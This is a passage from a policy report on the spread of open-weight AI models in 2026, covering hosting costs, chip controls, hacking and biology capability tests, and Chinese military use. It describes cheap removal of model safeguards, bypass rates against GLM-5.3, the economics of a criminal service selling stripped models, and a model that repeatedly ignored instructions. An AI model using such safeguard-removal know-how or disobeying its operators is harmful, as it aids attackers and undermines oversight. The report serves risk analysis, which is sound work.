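Most users don't need to run the model themselves. DigitalOcean, Dugan's employer, sells K3 in three ways. A customer can pay per token without managing any servers, have the company run a dedicated copy, or rent only the chips and do the rest alone. NVIDIA also offers K3 as a trial service. When a customer pays per token, the host supplies the chips, installation, repairs and spare capacity, but the customer still has to connect the model to other programs and judge its output.

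A host that sells tokens can monitor more than one that rents out bare chips, because it processes every prompt. A company renting out chips knows who is paying but normally doesn't read what the customer runs. Dugan recommends hosted services partly because many of them don't store what users send. This suits a hospital with patient records, but it also means a host may notice much less misuse than a developer monitoring its own closed model.

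Customers also may not need an altered copy. The British and American testers found that K3's safeguards, in the version Moonshot hosted before publishing the weights, did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking. A malicious user can therefore attempt hacking with an ordinary account, as long as the host doesn't intervene.

### Whether size keeps dangerous users out

Concordia AI and Z.AI expect well-resourced actors to account for most misuse of the largest models. The costs above are consistent with this, but only for people who want their own copy. Renting the chips costs $20,000 to $63,000 a month, which is beyond a lone extremist and most small cells, but a successful ransomware gang or a rich sect would be well-resourced enough to pay it. For a violent group, finding the engineers and renting the chips without attracting attention is harder than paying.

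The opposing view is that size is only a logistical barrier, and that everyone can get past it once one party with the means serves the model to others. That party could strip K3's safeguards and sell access from a country whose authorities don't interfere. Altering the model would be the cheaper step. Crosley cites an Anthropic team, new to the task, that removed GLM-5.3's safeguards with about $4,400 worth of computing, while other developers published stripped versions within days of the model's release.

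Such a service could probably pay for itself. Split among 40 regular customers, a server's rent comes to between $500 and $1,600 each per month, which criminals who earn money from fraud or extortion could afford. The operator would need only one or two engineers. Tse and colleagues may not disagree, since they warn of how far one altered copy can spread.

However, a criminal host gives police back some of the opportunities to intervene that they lost when the model was published. It has a payment system, a network address and expensive machines in a known place, all of which police can seize or secretly take over. Its customers would also have to reveal their plans to strangers who might be keeping records. A violent group with good security would see that danger, but an impatient fraudster might not care. The difficulty of running a large model therefore protects better against the most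 secretive users than against the most numerous ones. It offers no protection against misuse of models that fit on a workstation, which improve every year.

### What chip controls and cloud rules can still reach

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after a model is published, but only at the right chokepoints. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to two closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide. No government can get K3 switched off this way, because no company controls all the copies, but governments can still restrict access to the hardware needed to run it.

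Chip controls are better at preventing training than use. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips in one place, and a shortage is hard to hide. Serving K3 takes only 8 to 16 chips. The $160 million smuggling case that Gomes cites involved Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips and lasted only from October 2024 to May 2025. If the chips cost about $35,000 each, that was some 4,500 chips, enough to run nearly 300 private copies of K3 on H200s. So a control that stops nine chips in ten might ruin a training project and still leave more than enough chips to serve a model.

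Buyers can also use weaker hardware. Gomes quotes an earlier study by Sastry and colleagues, who expect those cut off from good chips to smuggle them, rent them from a cloud company or use more chips of a lower grade. The user with the H200s took roughly the last option, though not because of any control. These older chips can store K3's four-bit weights but must convert them before calculating with them. A single request ran at 16.8 tokens a second, compared with 111 on eight of Nvidia's newer chips, which is slow for an agent but faster than most people read.

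The controls that Gomes wants to build into chips could also confirm a chip's location or block large unregistered workloads, which might eventually expose a large hidden service. But chips already sold lack these controls and will keep working for years, and an installation of eight chips is small enough to fall below most thresholds.

Rules for cloud companies would cover the cheapest way to run a private copy, which is to rent the hardware instead of buying it for half a million dollars. A government could require providers to verify anyone who rents eight or more linked accelerators. This would barely affect legitimate customers, but a criminal group would need a front company. The rule would bind only providers within that government's reach, and customers they rejected could try other providers, of which GPUTable lists dozens.

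Providers are nevertheless concentrated in a few countries. Gomes cites a count of 49 public cloud regions with AI chips in the United States and China together, and 52 in the rest of the world. He also cites an estimate that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing power in AI clusters, and China about 15%. The two governments could therefore supervise most of the chips available for rent if they agreed on the rules.

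The same concentration leaves many states without any AI chips at home, but this is less of an obstacle to using a published model than to training one. If 2% of a civil service of 100,000 people have a request running at any moment, the servers must handle 2,000 requests at once. By Dugan's figures, one server has memory for about 300 requests of moderate length, so seven servers would hold them all, though several times as many might be needed to answer at a tolerable speed. The hardware would cost between $4 million and $20 million. Most governments could afford that, but hiring the engineers and guaranteeing the electricity might be harder for a poor one.

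## What downloaded models can do in tests, alone and with novices

Once a recipient has the hardware to run a published model, or a host willing to run it, the model's usefulness depends on how much of the skilled work it can do for them. A finished weapon needs very little skill from its user. To test how close models come to that, researchers have given them tasks to complete without human help, mostly in hacking. They have also given models to beginners, mostly in biology, to see whether a model can replace training and experienced colleagues.

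### An attack on a simulated company network

AISI and CAISI, the British and American testing institutes, published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot released the weights. They used The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attacker must complete 32 steps in order, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI built the simulation because hacking puzzles test one skill at a time, while a real attack requires a sequence of dozens of steps across many machines.

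UK AISI and CAISI report that K3 reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking, reached step 11, and the most capable American models averaged 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, so the other nine must have stopped at around step 15 on average. Four closed models had already completed it, and the best two did so in six and seven out of ten attempts.

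It isn't clear what stopped K3 in the other runs. In its study of earlier open models, AISI notes that a run may stall because the model lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it can't keep track of a long plan. The cause matters to a recipient because an attentive user or better supporting software can help with planning, but a user without rare hacking skills can't make up for a model that lacks them.

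The institutes conclude from the one full success only that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if somebody directs it and provides the initial access. The simulated network has no staff watching for intruders and no security software. It doesn't penalize actions that would set off alarms, and its designers made sure a path to the goal exists. A real attacker also has to get into the network, for instance with a stolen password, and later turn the access into money.

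However, the comparison with American models understates K3's value to a criminal. The testers switched off those models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions have them on. K3's safeguards didn't interfere. Where a closed model's safeguards work, a criminal would therefore find a smaller difference between it and K3 than the one between steps 17 and 28.5.

### Turning a known flaw into an exploit

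The institutes also ran ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University. An exploit is code that uses a flaw in a program to make it do something its owner doesn't want. ExploitBench contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the programs in web pages. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) explains that the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, so it doesn't have to discover the flaw. It then tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. The stages run from reaching the faulty code and crashing the program, through reading and changing its memory, to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target.

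K3 scored 32%, which is the share of 16 markers of progress that it reached across all 41 flaws. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives the most capable models' average score as 76.2%. A model can reach many of the markers without taking control of the target. K3 didn't achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models did so on 20 on average. K3 could therefore do a good part of the preparation for an attack, but it couldn't take control of the target, which an attacker usually needs to do.

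That was in July, and by September Z.ai had a stronger model, GLM-5.3. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* lists the scores that Z.ai itself reported for the model.

| Model | Weights | ExploitBench score | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 21% and 24% | CAISI; AISI and CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 32% | AISI and CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 54% | Z.ai |
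| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 38% | CAISI |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 41% | CAISI |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 57% | CAISI |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Closed | 78% | Z.ai |

GLM-5.2's two scores show that even official results can vary by a few points. Z.ai's figures may differ from CAISI's by more than that, because CAISI runs its own version of the test. Still, GLM-5.3 seems to have come close to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced only in April and released to a limited group because of its hacking ability.

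Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, says the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that all the improvement came from post-training. It adds that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". A developer can therefore release a model with an ability it did not set out to create. As with K3.1 Pro, further training at a laboratory's scale added far more than OpenAI's researchers got from training gpt-oss on hacking puzzles.

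### Tests closer to real attacks

Irregular, an AI security company, ran its own copy of K3 through three sets of tasks. According to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, K3 did well on short technical problems and became the first open-weight model to solve one of the company's multi-stage attack scenarios. On the hardest set, which requires finding new flaws in real software, it made progress but had no verified success. Irregular thinks the best closed models lead more in reliability than in hacking knowledge, meaning they more often recover from setbacks and turn partial progress into results.

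GLM-5.3 later completed three of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In separate tests, it repeatedly ignored instructions, so a criminal who uses such a model still has to supervise it. An agent that departs from its instructions may alert the victim or waste the attempt.

Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) also examined GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, they judge that it can build complete exploits by itself. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has reason to stress the danger of free rivals, but CAISI had independently found that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

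The most worrying result comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox, a widely used browser, into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Open-source developers often publish a fix in their code before users receive the update, so anyone who can work out the flaw from the fix has some time to exploit it. Firefox is a real and well-maintained product, so the result partly answers the objection that test networks are artificial. Each exploit needs only one click from the victim, but an attacker would still have to get that click, and the exploit stops working on computers that have installed the update.

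The same ability helps defenders. Z.ai has published a list of 2,436 flaws found in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux operating system. The Firefox result suggests that even a few days' delay in releasing fixes for such flaws matters.

Neither AISI nor CAISI appears to have published an assessment of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The main evidence on its hacking ability is therefore Moonshot's own score, which Constantin reported as 81% after the removal of hacking data. That score comes from a different test, so it can't show whether K3.1 Pro is better or worse than GLM-5.3 at writing exploits.

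### How far open models trail closed ones

Estimates from the past year of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones range from about three months to eight or more. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched the best open-weight model's score on an index of general tests. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier.

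| Source | Open model | What the tests cover | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General ability | 6 months |
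| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models since January | General ability | 4 months |

Part of the difference comes from what the tests measure. AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need ten years of experience. On these, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On the long simulated attack, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months old. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulations than short tasks, but it fits Irregular's observation that open models trail most in reliability over long jobs.

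However, an open model can lag behind closed models less in hacking than in overall ability. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was similar at hacking to a closed model from February 2026, but similar overall to one from December 2025.

The measured lag of open models also depends on whether developers have been able to see the test questions. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 sets of tests, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. This is probably because public questions end up in training data, or because developers tune their models to do well on well-known tests. Z.ai, for example, placed GLM-5.2's programming ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but the model scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on a private CAISI programming test. Someone who relies on published scores may therefore get a less capable model than expected.

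Raschka's figure also depends on the day it is measured. K3.1 Pro's lag was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day after that because no better open-weight model appeared. Most other estimates compare release dates, which gives the shortest lag. By Raschka's measure, K3 was 95 days behind at its release. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports a much longer lag for another leading Chinese model tested in April.

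All these estimates count only closed models that testers could use. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. If so, open models are further behind the best existing models than these estimates indicate. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated a lag of up to a year for models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card.

### Why a lag does not measure danger

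Open models can become more dangerous even if their lag behind closed models stays the same. Researchers at Lyptus Research measured hacking ability by the longest tasks a model could manage, timed by how long a human expert would need. The Decoder reports that this length was doubling every 5.7 months and had reached about three hours for the best closed models, with open models about 5.7 months behind. Open models could therefore manage tasks of about an hour and a half. If the doubling time and the lag both held for another year, that would rise to more than six hours.

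Safety depends on whether a model has become capable of a particular kind of harm. According to Irregular, every publicly tested model scored zero on its multi-stage scenarios at the end of 2025, so the lag of several months between open and closed models made no difference for this kind of attack. Closed models began to solve the scenarios in early 2026, K3 solved one in the summer, and GLM-5.3 had solved three by October. That month, Epoch AI still estimated that open models were six to seven months behind on hacking, within the range AISI had measured for 2025.

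In the Lyptus study, one closed model's task length rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the researchers let it process ten million tokens instead of two million. That is more than the gain from 5.7 months of progress. An attacker who can afford long runs on an open-weight model may therefore do better than one who uses a newer closed model sparingly.

AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix flaws before attackers get a similar model without safeguards. It also warns that its estimate can't be used to predict how soon open models will match unusually large jumps, such as the one Mythos Preview made in April. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 came close to matching that jump within about five months.

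### Novices in a biology laboratory

In hacking, a model can do much of the work itself. Laboratory biology needs a person to carry out the experiments, so the model's value there depends on whether it can guide a novice. Dennis and other writers on nuclear weapons would expect this to be difficult, because much of the skill is tacit knowledge.

Between June and August 2025, Active Site, a research organization in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). It randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use only the internet, including search engines and videos, while the other could also use the leading models of the time from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Participants had eight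 weeks to complete a set of laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus. The team announced its methods in advance and took steps to keep knowledge of who was in which group from influencing the results.

In the group with models, 5.2% (four of about 76 people) completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% (five of about 76) in the group without. If models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about three times in four. The groups also did not differ significantly in their success at the individual tasks.

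The trial makes it unlikely that models of mid-2025 could turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers within two months. It is much less informative about smaller effects, because so few people in either group finished. Even if ten people with models had succeeded against five without, the difference would not have been statistically significant. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports a positive trend, with the model group ahead on 16 of 17 more detailed measures. Those measures overlap, since a person who does well at one stage is more likely to do well at the next, so they are weaker evidence than 17 independent measures would be. The most plausible reading is that models gave a modest benefit, and the data make a benefit greater than about 2.6-fold unlikely.

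The result surprised people who had looked only at models' test scores. In reflections published by METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's senior researchers recalls that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions about solving laboratory problems in their own specialties. Those questions clearly described what had gone wrong. A beginner in the lab may not notice a problem, or may describe it too vaguely for the model to help, so even a model that gives expert answers can be a poor substitute for a colleague who is watching.

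The trial also doesn't measure how likely an attack is. A group that wanted to cause an outbreak would need to obtain materials, avoid detection and complete every stage, though it would have longer than the trial's eight weeks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters how the trial's results would relate to the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. They expected that likelihood to about double if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. This is only a judgment, but it shows that the forecasters regarded laboratory skill as one obstacle among several.

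### Novices at a computer

Novices did much better with models on biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of tasks relevant to biological security. Participants had up to 13 hours for the hardest problems. On some tasks, the novices with models even outperformed experts. The models' usual safeguards did not prevent these gains.

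The thirteen-hour computer study and the eight-week laboratory study test different parts of the same task. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, recommends reading them together. A model can apparently supply much of the knowledge that a beginner lacks, such as how to analyze a problem or choose between methods, but in 2025 it could not give beginners the ability to carry out the method. The Nth Country Experiment left the same gap, since its participants designed a bomb but did not build one.

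This barrier may partly fall even if the models don't improve, as it did when manufacturers automated PCR. A person who can plan the work with a model's help could also pay a laboratory to do part of it, although each order gives a supplier a chance to ask questions.

Both studies also chose people with little or no experience, but a violent group could recruit experts. Aum Shinrikyo recruited scientists, and a state programme has trained biologists from the start. Such people already have the hands-on skill and may lack only advice from outside their specialty, which is what models are best at giving. They might therefore gain more from a model than novices do, but they also need it less because they can read the literature and ask colleagues. Neither study shows which effect is larger, so their results are no reason to worry less about trained users.

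### Whether the trials apply to open models

The laboratory trial used closed models, but the open-weight models of late 2026 are more capable in general than any its participants had. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which came out four months after the trial ended, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is well ahead of GLM-5.2's generation. If open models lag closed ones by four to eight months, they would have caught up with the trial's models between late 2025 and early 2026. Anyone could therefore have downloaded a roughly comparable model by about the time the results appeared in February 2026.

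A model with strong general ability can still be weak in biology, especially if its developer filtered the training data, but the evidence suggests that GLM-5.2 has no large shortfall there. The safety organization SaferAI found it only a few months behind leading closed models on both hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. It refused none of SaferAI's tasks. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than American models did, but the test didn't measure whether the answers were correct.

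A novice with a current open-weight model would therefore probably get at least as much help as the trial's participants, with fewer refusals. Only another laboratory trial could show how much more. The best models of 2026 are far better than those of mid-2025 at long tasks on a computer, but Hong and colleagues' participants struggled with physical work, where progress may be slower. The first trial took eight weeks to run and another six months to be published, so the models tested in a repeat begun today would probably also be outdated by publication.

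## States and companies that build on other people's models

The trials with beginners tested individuals working alone. States and companies already employ specialists, so they more often struggle to get those people to work differently. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz proposes adoption-capacity theory, which holds that the spread of a new way of fighting depends on how much money it takes and how much an organization must change to use it.

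### What the theory predicts for open models

Aircraft carriers demand a great deal of money and organizational change. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Horowitz writes that the British navy invented the carrier in 1918 but was so committed to battleships that it mainly saw carriers as a way to launch spotter planes for the battleships. Japan and the United States had less invested in battleships and turned the carrier into a mobile airfield. The Soviet Union tried to adopt carrier warfare for decades and failed. Suicide bombing costs little, but a group loses a member and that member's experience in every attack. Horowitz thinks such organizational demands explain why older groups such as the Provisional IRA never adopted it, while al-Qaeda did.

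He classes nuclear weapons as very expensive but organizationally undemanding, because an army that has a bomb doesn't need to reorganize itself to benefit. A state can pay for its programme gradually, and even a crude bomb makes it much more powerful. Building one still takes working institutions, as Libya's failure shows.

An open-weight model presents nearly the opposite problem to a bomb, because publication removes most of the expense but the recipient still has to change how its people work. If the theory is right, Hinton has correctly identified the financial obstacle, but a bomb is a poor guide to what happens once that obstacle is gone. Horowitz's example of the railways is a better guide. In the mid-19th century, every country in Europe got access to railways, rifles and the telegraph at around the same time. Prussia was the first to work out how to combine them to move its forces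 quickly, and the others then adapted their armies.

The theory predicts that organizations almost everywhere will try open models soon after publication, because trying them costs little. They will start with work they already do, such as translating or summarizing, which threatens nobody's position. Horowitz cites Project Maven, an American programme that uses AI to analyze drone footage and does not affect the military's most prestigious jobs. The theory also predicts that uses that would change who makes decisions will come later and fail more often. The US Air Force, which fighter pilots dominate, hesitated even to invest in drones.

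The theory has weaknesses. Horowitz used terrorist groups' age to measure how flexible they were, but critics writing for H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, argue that size would be a better measure. The two measures give opposite predictions for a large young organization, and for a small old one. Horowitz also warns of circular reasoning, since it is hard to tell whether an organization can adopt a technology until it has tried. And he developed the theory for major innovations in warfare, but in 2018 he thought no use of AI yet counted as one. The theory is still useful because it implies that announcements and experiments should be plentiful whether or not anyone is adopting the technology, so only regular use is good evidence of adoption.

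### Llama in Chinese military research

The best-known early military case is ChatBIT, a chatbot for intelligence work. Six Chinese researchers built it on a 13-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta, according to a Reuters report in The Japan Times (2024). They came from three institutions, two of them under the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese military's leading research body. They wanted a tool to gather and process intelligence and give reliable information for operational decisions. They fine-tuned the model on 100,000 records of military dialogue, according to The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions*.

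The computing for such a job is now very cheap. If each of the 100,000 records had about 500 tokens and the model went through them three times, the total would be 150 million tokens, which would cost $72 at Together AI's current price of $0.48 per million. An outsider would find it much harder to get the military records.

*PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) reports that ChatBIT beat Vicuna-13B, another model based on Llama, on two standard scores for translation and summarizing. ChatBIT also described the US Army Research Laboratory accurately, while Vicuna got it wrong. The estimate of 90% of GPT-4's performance that sometimes appears in accounts of ChatBIT is for Vicuna. Vicuna dates from March 2023, so beating it a year later was not very impressive. The two scores are also a poor guide to whether an intelligence officer can trust an answer.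 ChatBIT's developers considered it ready for deployment, but their tests are not evidence that any unit used it.

Cheung describes other, similar studies. Researchers at AVIC, the state aircraft maker, used Llama 2 to help plan radar jamming in simulated air combat, and their reward scores rose by 25 to 31%. Reward scores measure success by rules the researchers choose, so the gain might not carry over to a real radar. A research institute at the arms maker Norinco has explored using Llama 2 to control simulated troops in training exercises.

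Meta's licence prohibited military use, and the company told Reuters that the use was unauthorized (Pomfret and Pang, 2024), but Meta had no way to stop it. The case doesn't show that China's military depended on Meta for long. Alibaba and DeepSeek had already published capable models of their own by the time the story came out in November 2024.

### DeepSeek in military procurement

Chinese military buyers began asking for DeepSeek by name in 2025. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) reports dozens of procurement documents from a six-month period that explicitly called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. Taiwan News (2025) cites a lower Reuters count of about a dozen tenders that year. Both counts are tiny compared with the roughly 25,000 notices the military's procurement platform posts every day, although the most sensitive purchases probably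 never appear there.

In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick describe requests from a collection of thousands of AI-related procurement documents. A report by two US House committees describes later requests, which IANS summarizes in *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026).

| Date | What the buyer wanted | Models named | Source |
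|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model for a military office network | GLM | IANS |
| March 2025 | A training ground for hacking and defence | DeepSeek and others | McFaul and Bresnick |
| May 2025 | 16 Nvidia H100 chips for electromagnetic and infrared modeling | DeepSeek-70B, Qwen-32B | McFaul and Bresnick |
| August 2025 | Translation, document writing, flight-path and image analysis | DeepSeek | McFaul and Bresnick |
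| January 2026 | Servers for a command information system | Qwen, DeepSeek | IANS |
| May 2026 | Software and agents on a network without internet access | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax | IANS |
| July 2026 | Medical records and advice on clinical decisions | DeepSeek or Qwen | IANS |

Much of this is office work, as the theory predicts, but McFaul and Bresnick also found a request for a DeepSeek system to command groups of unmanned vehicles, and another for a model to use in propaganda and "psychological attack". The May 2025 request suggests that a Chinese military laboratory was probably still planning to use a model derived from American weights, because DeepSeek made its 70-billion-parameter model by fine-tuning Meta's Llama.

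A request doesn't show that a unit got what it asked for. In November 2024, the military invited bids for robot dogs that would scout together and clear explosives, but Reuters couldn't establish whether anyone had delivered them, according to the Taipei Times (2025). The House committees found a July notice for another hacking training ground with DeepSeek, but no live operation in which the military had used the model. Both that notice and the one from March 2025 specify "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration", so they may concern the same project. McFaul and Bresnick say that procurement documents don't support comprehensive claims about what the military has adopted.

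There is some evidence of contracts and use as well as requests. Cheung and Lau report that private companies have won most of the contracts for DeepSeek tools, which they attribute to state-owned firms being more cautious. One of the biggest contracts went to 100 Trust, a company in a coal-mining province. A senior aircraft designer who had worked on two of China's carrier-based fighters said in 2025 that his team was using DeepSeek. In February 2025, Norinco unveiled the P60, a military vehicle "powered by DeepSeek" that can carry out combat-support operations by itself at 50 kilometers an hour, according to TechCentral's *How Beijing's army of robot dogs and AI drones could redefine warfare* (2025). R1 had come out only weeks earlier, so Norinco had little time to integrate and test the model, and the announcement may have had more to do with publicity than with what the vehicle could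 do.

Chinese military experts themselves have doubts about DeepSeek's models. According to Cheung and Lau, specialists at the army's artillery academy consider R1 too large for small autonomous vehicles and warn that V3 sometimes assigns targets too aggressively. Defence research institutes found that response times varied and that results were hard to reproduce when the network was under stress. Some of the tests were also too small to justify much confidence. Before DeepSeek's rise, Bresnick had reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI and warfare and found that Chinese defence experts saw several technological obstacles to using military AI effectively.

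Cheung and Lau call the adoption of DeepSeek "nascent". Police use is also at an early stage. Most projects are pilots, and officers mainly use the model for basic tasks such as drafting documents. The CSET analysts, however, call the breadth and pace of the military's experiments remarkable, according to The Decoder. The two judgments are compatible, because experimenting with a model is easier than adopting it widely. Both also mostly describe 2025, and after two years of trials the military may now be ready to expand the ones that worked.

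In an early overview of open models, CSET suggested that armed forces might find them too unreliable for sensitive work and choose closed models instead. The Chinese notices show one reason a military might still prefer open weights: it can run them on an isolated network.

Keeping weights private would not have excluded the Chinese military from American AI altogether. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, which found that military researchers had used answers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's closed models to train Chinese models.

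### State-linked hackers

The evidence of operational use is firmer in hacking. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, reported that emails sent to Ukrainian government bodies contained malware called LAMEHUG. The program sent requests to Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which returned commands for collecting information and documents from the infected computer. CERT-UA attributed the attack, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments link to Russian military intelligence.

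The model added little to what the hackers could already do. Any competent programmer can write such commands, and APT28 has carried out sophisticated attacks for many years. The main benefit may have been that security software couldn't find the commands in the malware. The hackers also used a copy of Qwen hosted through Hugging Face, which was less work than running a private copy but also less secret.

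A more recent case suggests that AI can now carry out more of a cyberattack. Amazon's security researchers reported that AI agents had found and exploited an apparently unknown software flaw in attacks on universities in East Asia, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). The researchers attributed the attacks, again with moderate confidence, to a group linked to China. The agents ran on Cairn, an open-source framework. Such frameworks can direct open or closed models, so using one is not evidence that the hackers had downloaded any weights.

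### National models on foreign weights

Many governments want a model that works well in their own languages and that they can run on their own servers. In 2023, AI Singapore, a national research programme, trained its first SEA-LION models for Southeast Asian languages from scratch, with no more than 7 billion parameters each. It has since built larger versions on Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and, from November 2025, Alibaba's Qwen. Alibaba says the Qwen version was trained on more than 100 billion tokens of Southeast Asian text. That is 2,000 times as much text as a small fine-tuning job of 50 million tokens uses, but less than 1% of what Moonshot used to pretrain Kimi K2.

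Singapore switched from building a small model to adapting other people's larger ones, even though it is rich and has capable engineers. It got a better starting point each time a supplier published a new model. The programme contributed the regional text, the tests and the knowledge of what a good answer looks like in Thai or Tamil.

Ukraine announced in December 2025 that it would base its national model on Gemma. The mobile operator Kyivstar leads the project with the digital ministry. The announcement shows that a country at war considered this a realistic way to get its own model, but choosing a base is only the first step. In Russia, T-Bank built its T-pro models on Qwen and published them. Russian companies have limited access to Western chips and services, so they gain more from free weights than companies without those limits.

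South Korea's government held a competition to develop a "sovereign" model that would not depend on foreign ones. In January 2026 it eliminated Naver Cloud, part of the country's largest internet company, for using a pretrained image-processing component from Qwen. Another competitor, Upstage, was accused of deriving its model from Z.ai's GLM and showed its training records to rebut the claim. The dispute was partly about what counts as borrowing, since nearly every developer uses published designs and Naver had trained the language part of its model itself.

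Gomes points out that a country that can run someone else's model cheaply can't necessarily train one, or even adapt one to its language and laws. That difference matters a great deal to a government that wants development capacity, though little to a civil servant who wants a document translated.

### What Cursor added to Kimi

Cursor, a programming tool made by Anysphere in San Francisco, provides the best measure of what a skilled company can add to an existing model. In March 2026 it launched its own model, Composer 2, without mentioning that it had started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) explains that Cursor wanted its own model because it competes with Anthropic and OpenAI but also depends on their models, which gives it little control over its prices.

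Cursor trained Composer 2 in two phases, as its researcher Rush describes in *A technical report on Composer 2*. It first continued pretraining on a code-heavy mix of text to deepen the model's knowledge of programming. It then ran large-scale reinforcement learning in a setting that closely copied the Cursor program. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) also credits the company's own test, CursorBench, and its work on which behavior to reward. Composer 2 has 1.04 trillion parameters, about as many as the original Kimi K2.

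Cursor used far more computing than fine-tuning usually takes. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech*, Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, said that only about a quarter of the computing used to make the final model went into the base model. By that estimate, Cursor used about three times as much computing as Moonshot. Robinson had reason to emphasize his company's share, since he was answering criticism that Cursor had hidden the model's origin.

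His figure allows a rough estimate of the cost. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token. Kimi K2 has 32 billion active parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took about 3 × 10^24 operations. Three times that is 9 × 10^24. An H100 chip that does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would need 6.2 million hours for this, which would cost $12 million to $19 million at $2 to $3 an hour. The true cost was probably higher, because Moonshot had trained K2.5 well beyond K2 and reinforcement learning tends to use chips less efficiently.

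Even the low estimate of Cursor's spending is twelve times the million dollars that OpenAI's researchers assumed for their hypothetical attacker, and Cursor got much more for it. The report on Composer 2 describes the model's programming ability as comparable to that of leading models. Its successor, Composer 2.5, came out on 18 May and started from the same Kimi weights, and Cursor's own training used 85% of the computing, according to handyai (2026), in *Model Drop*. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 ranked third on an independent index of programming agents and second on cost per task.

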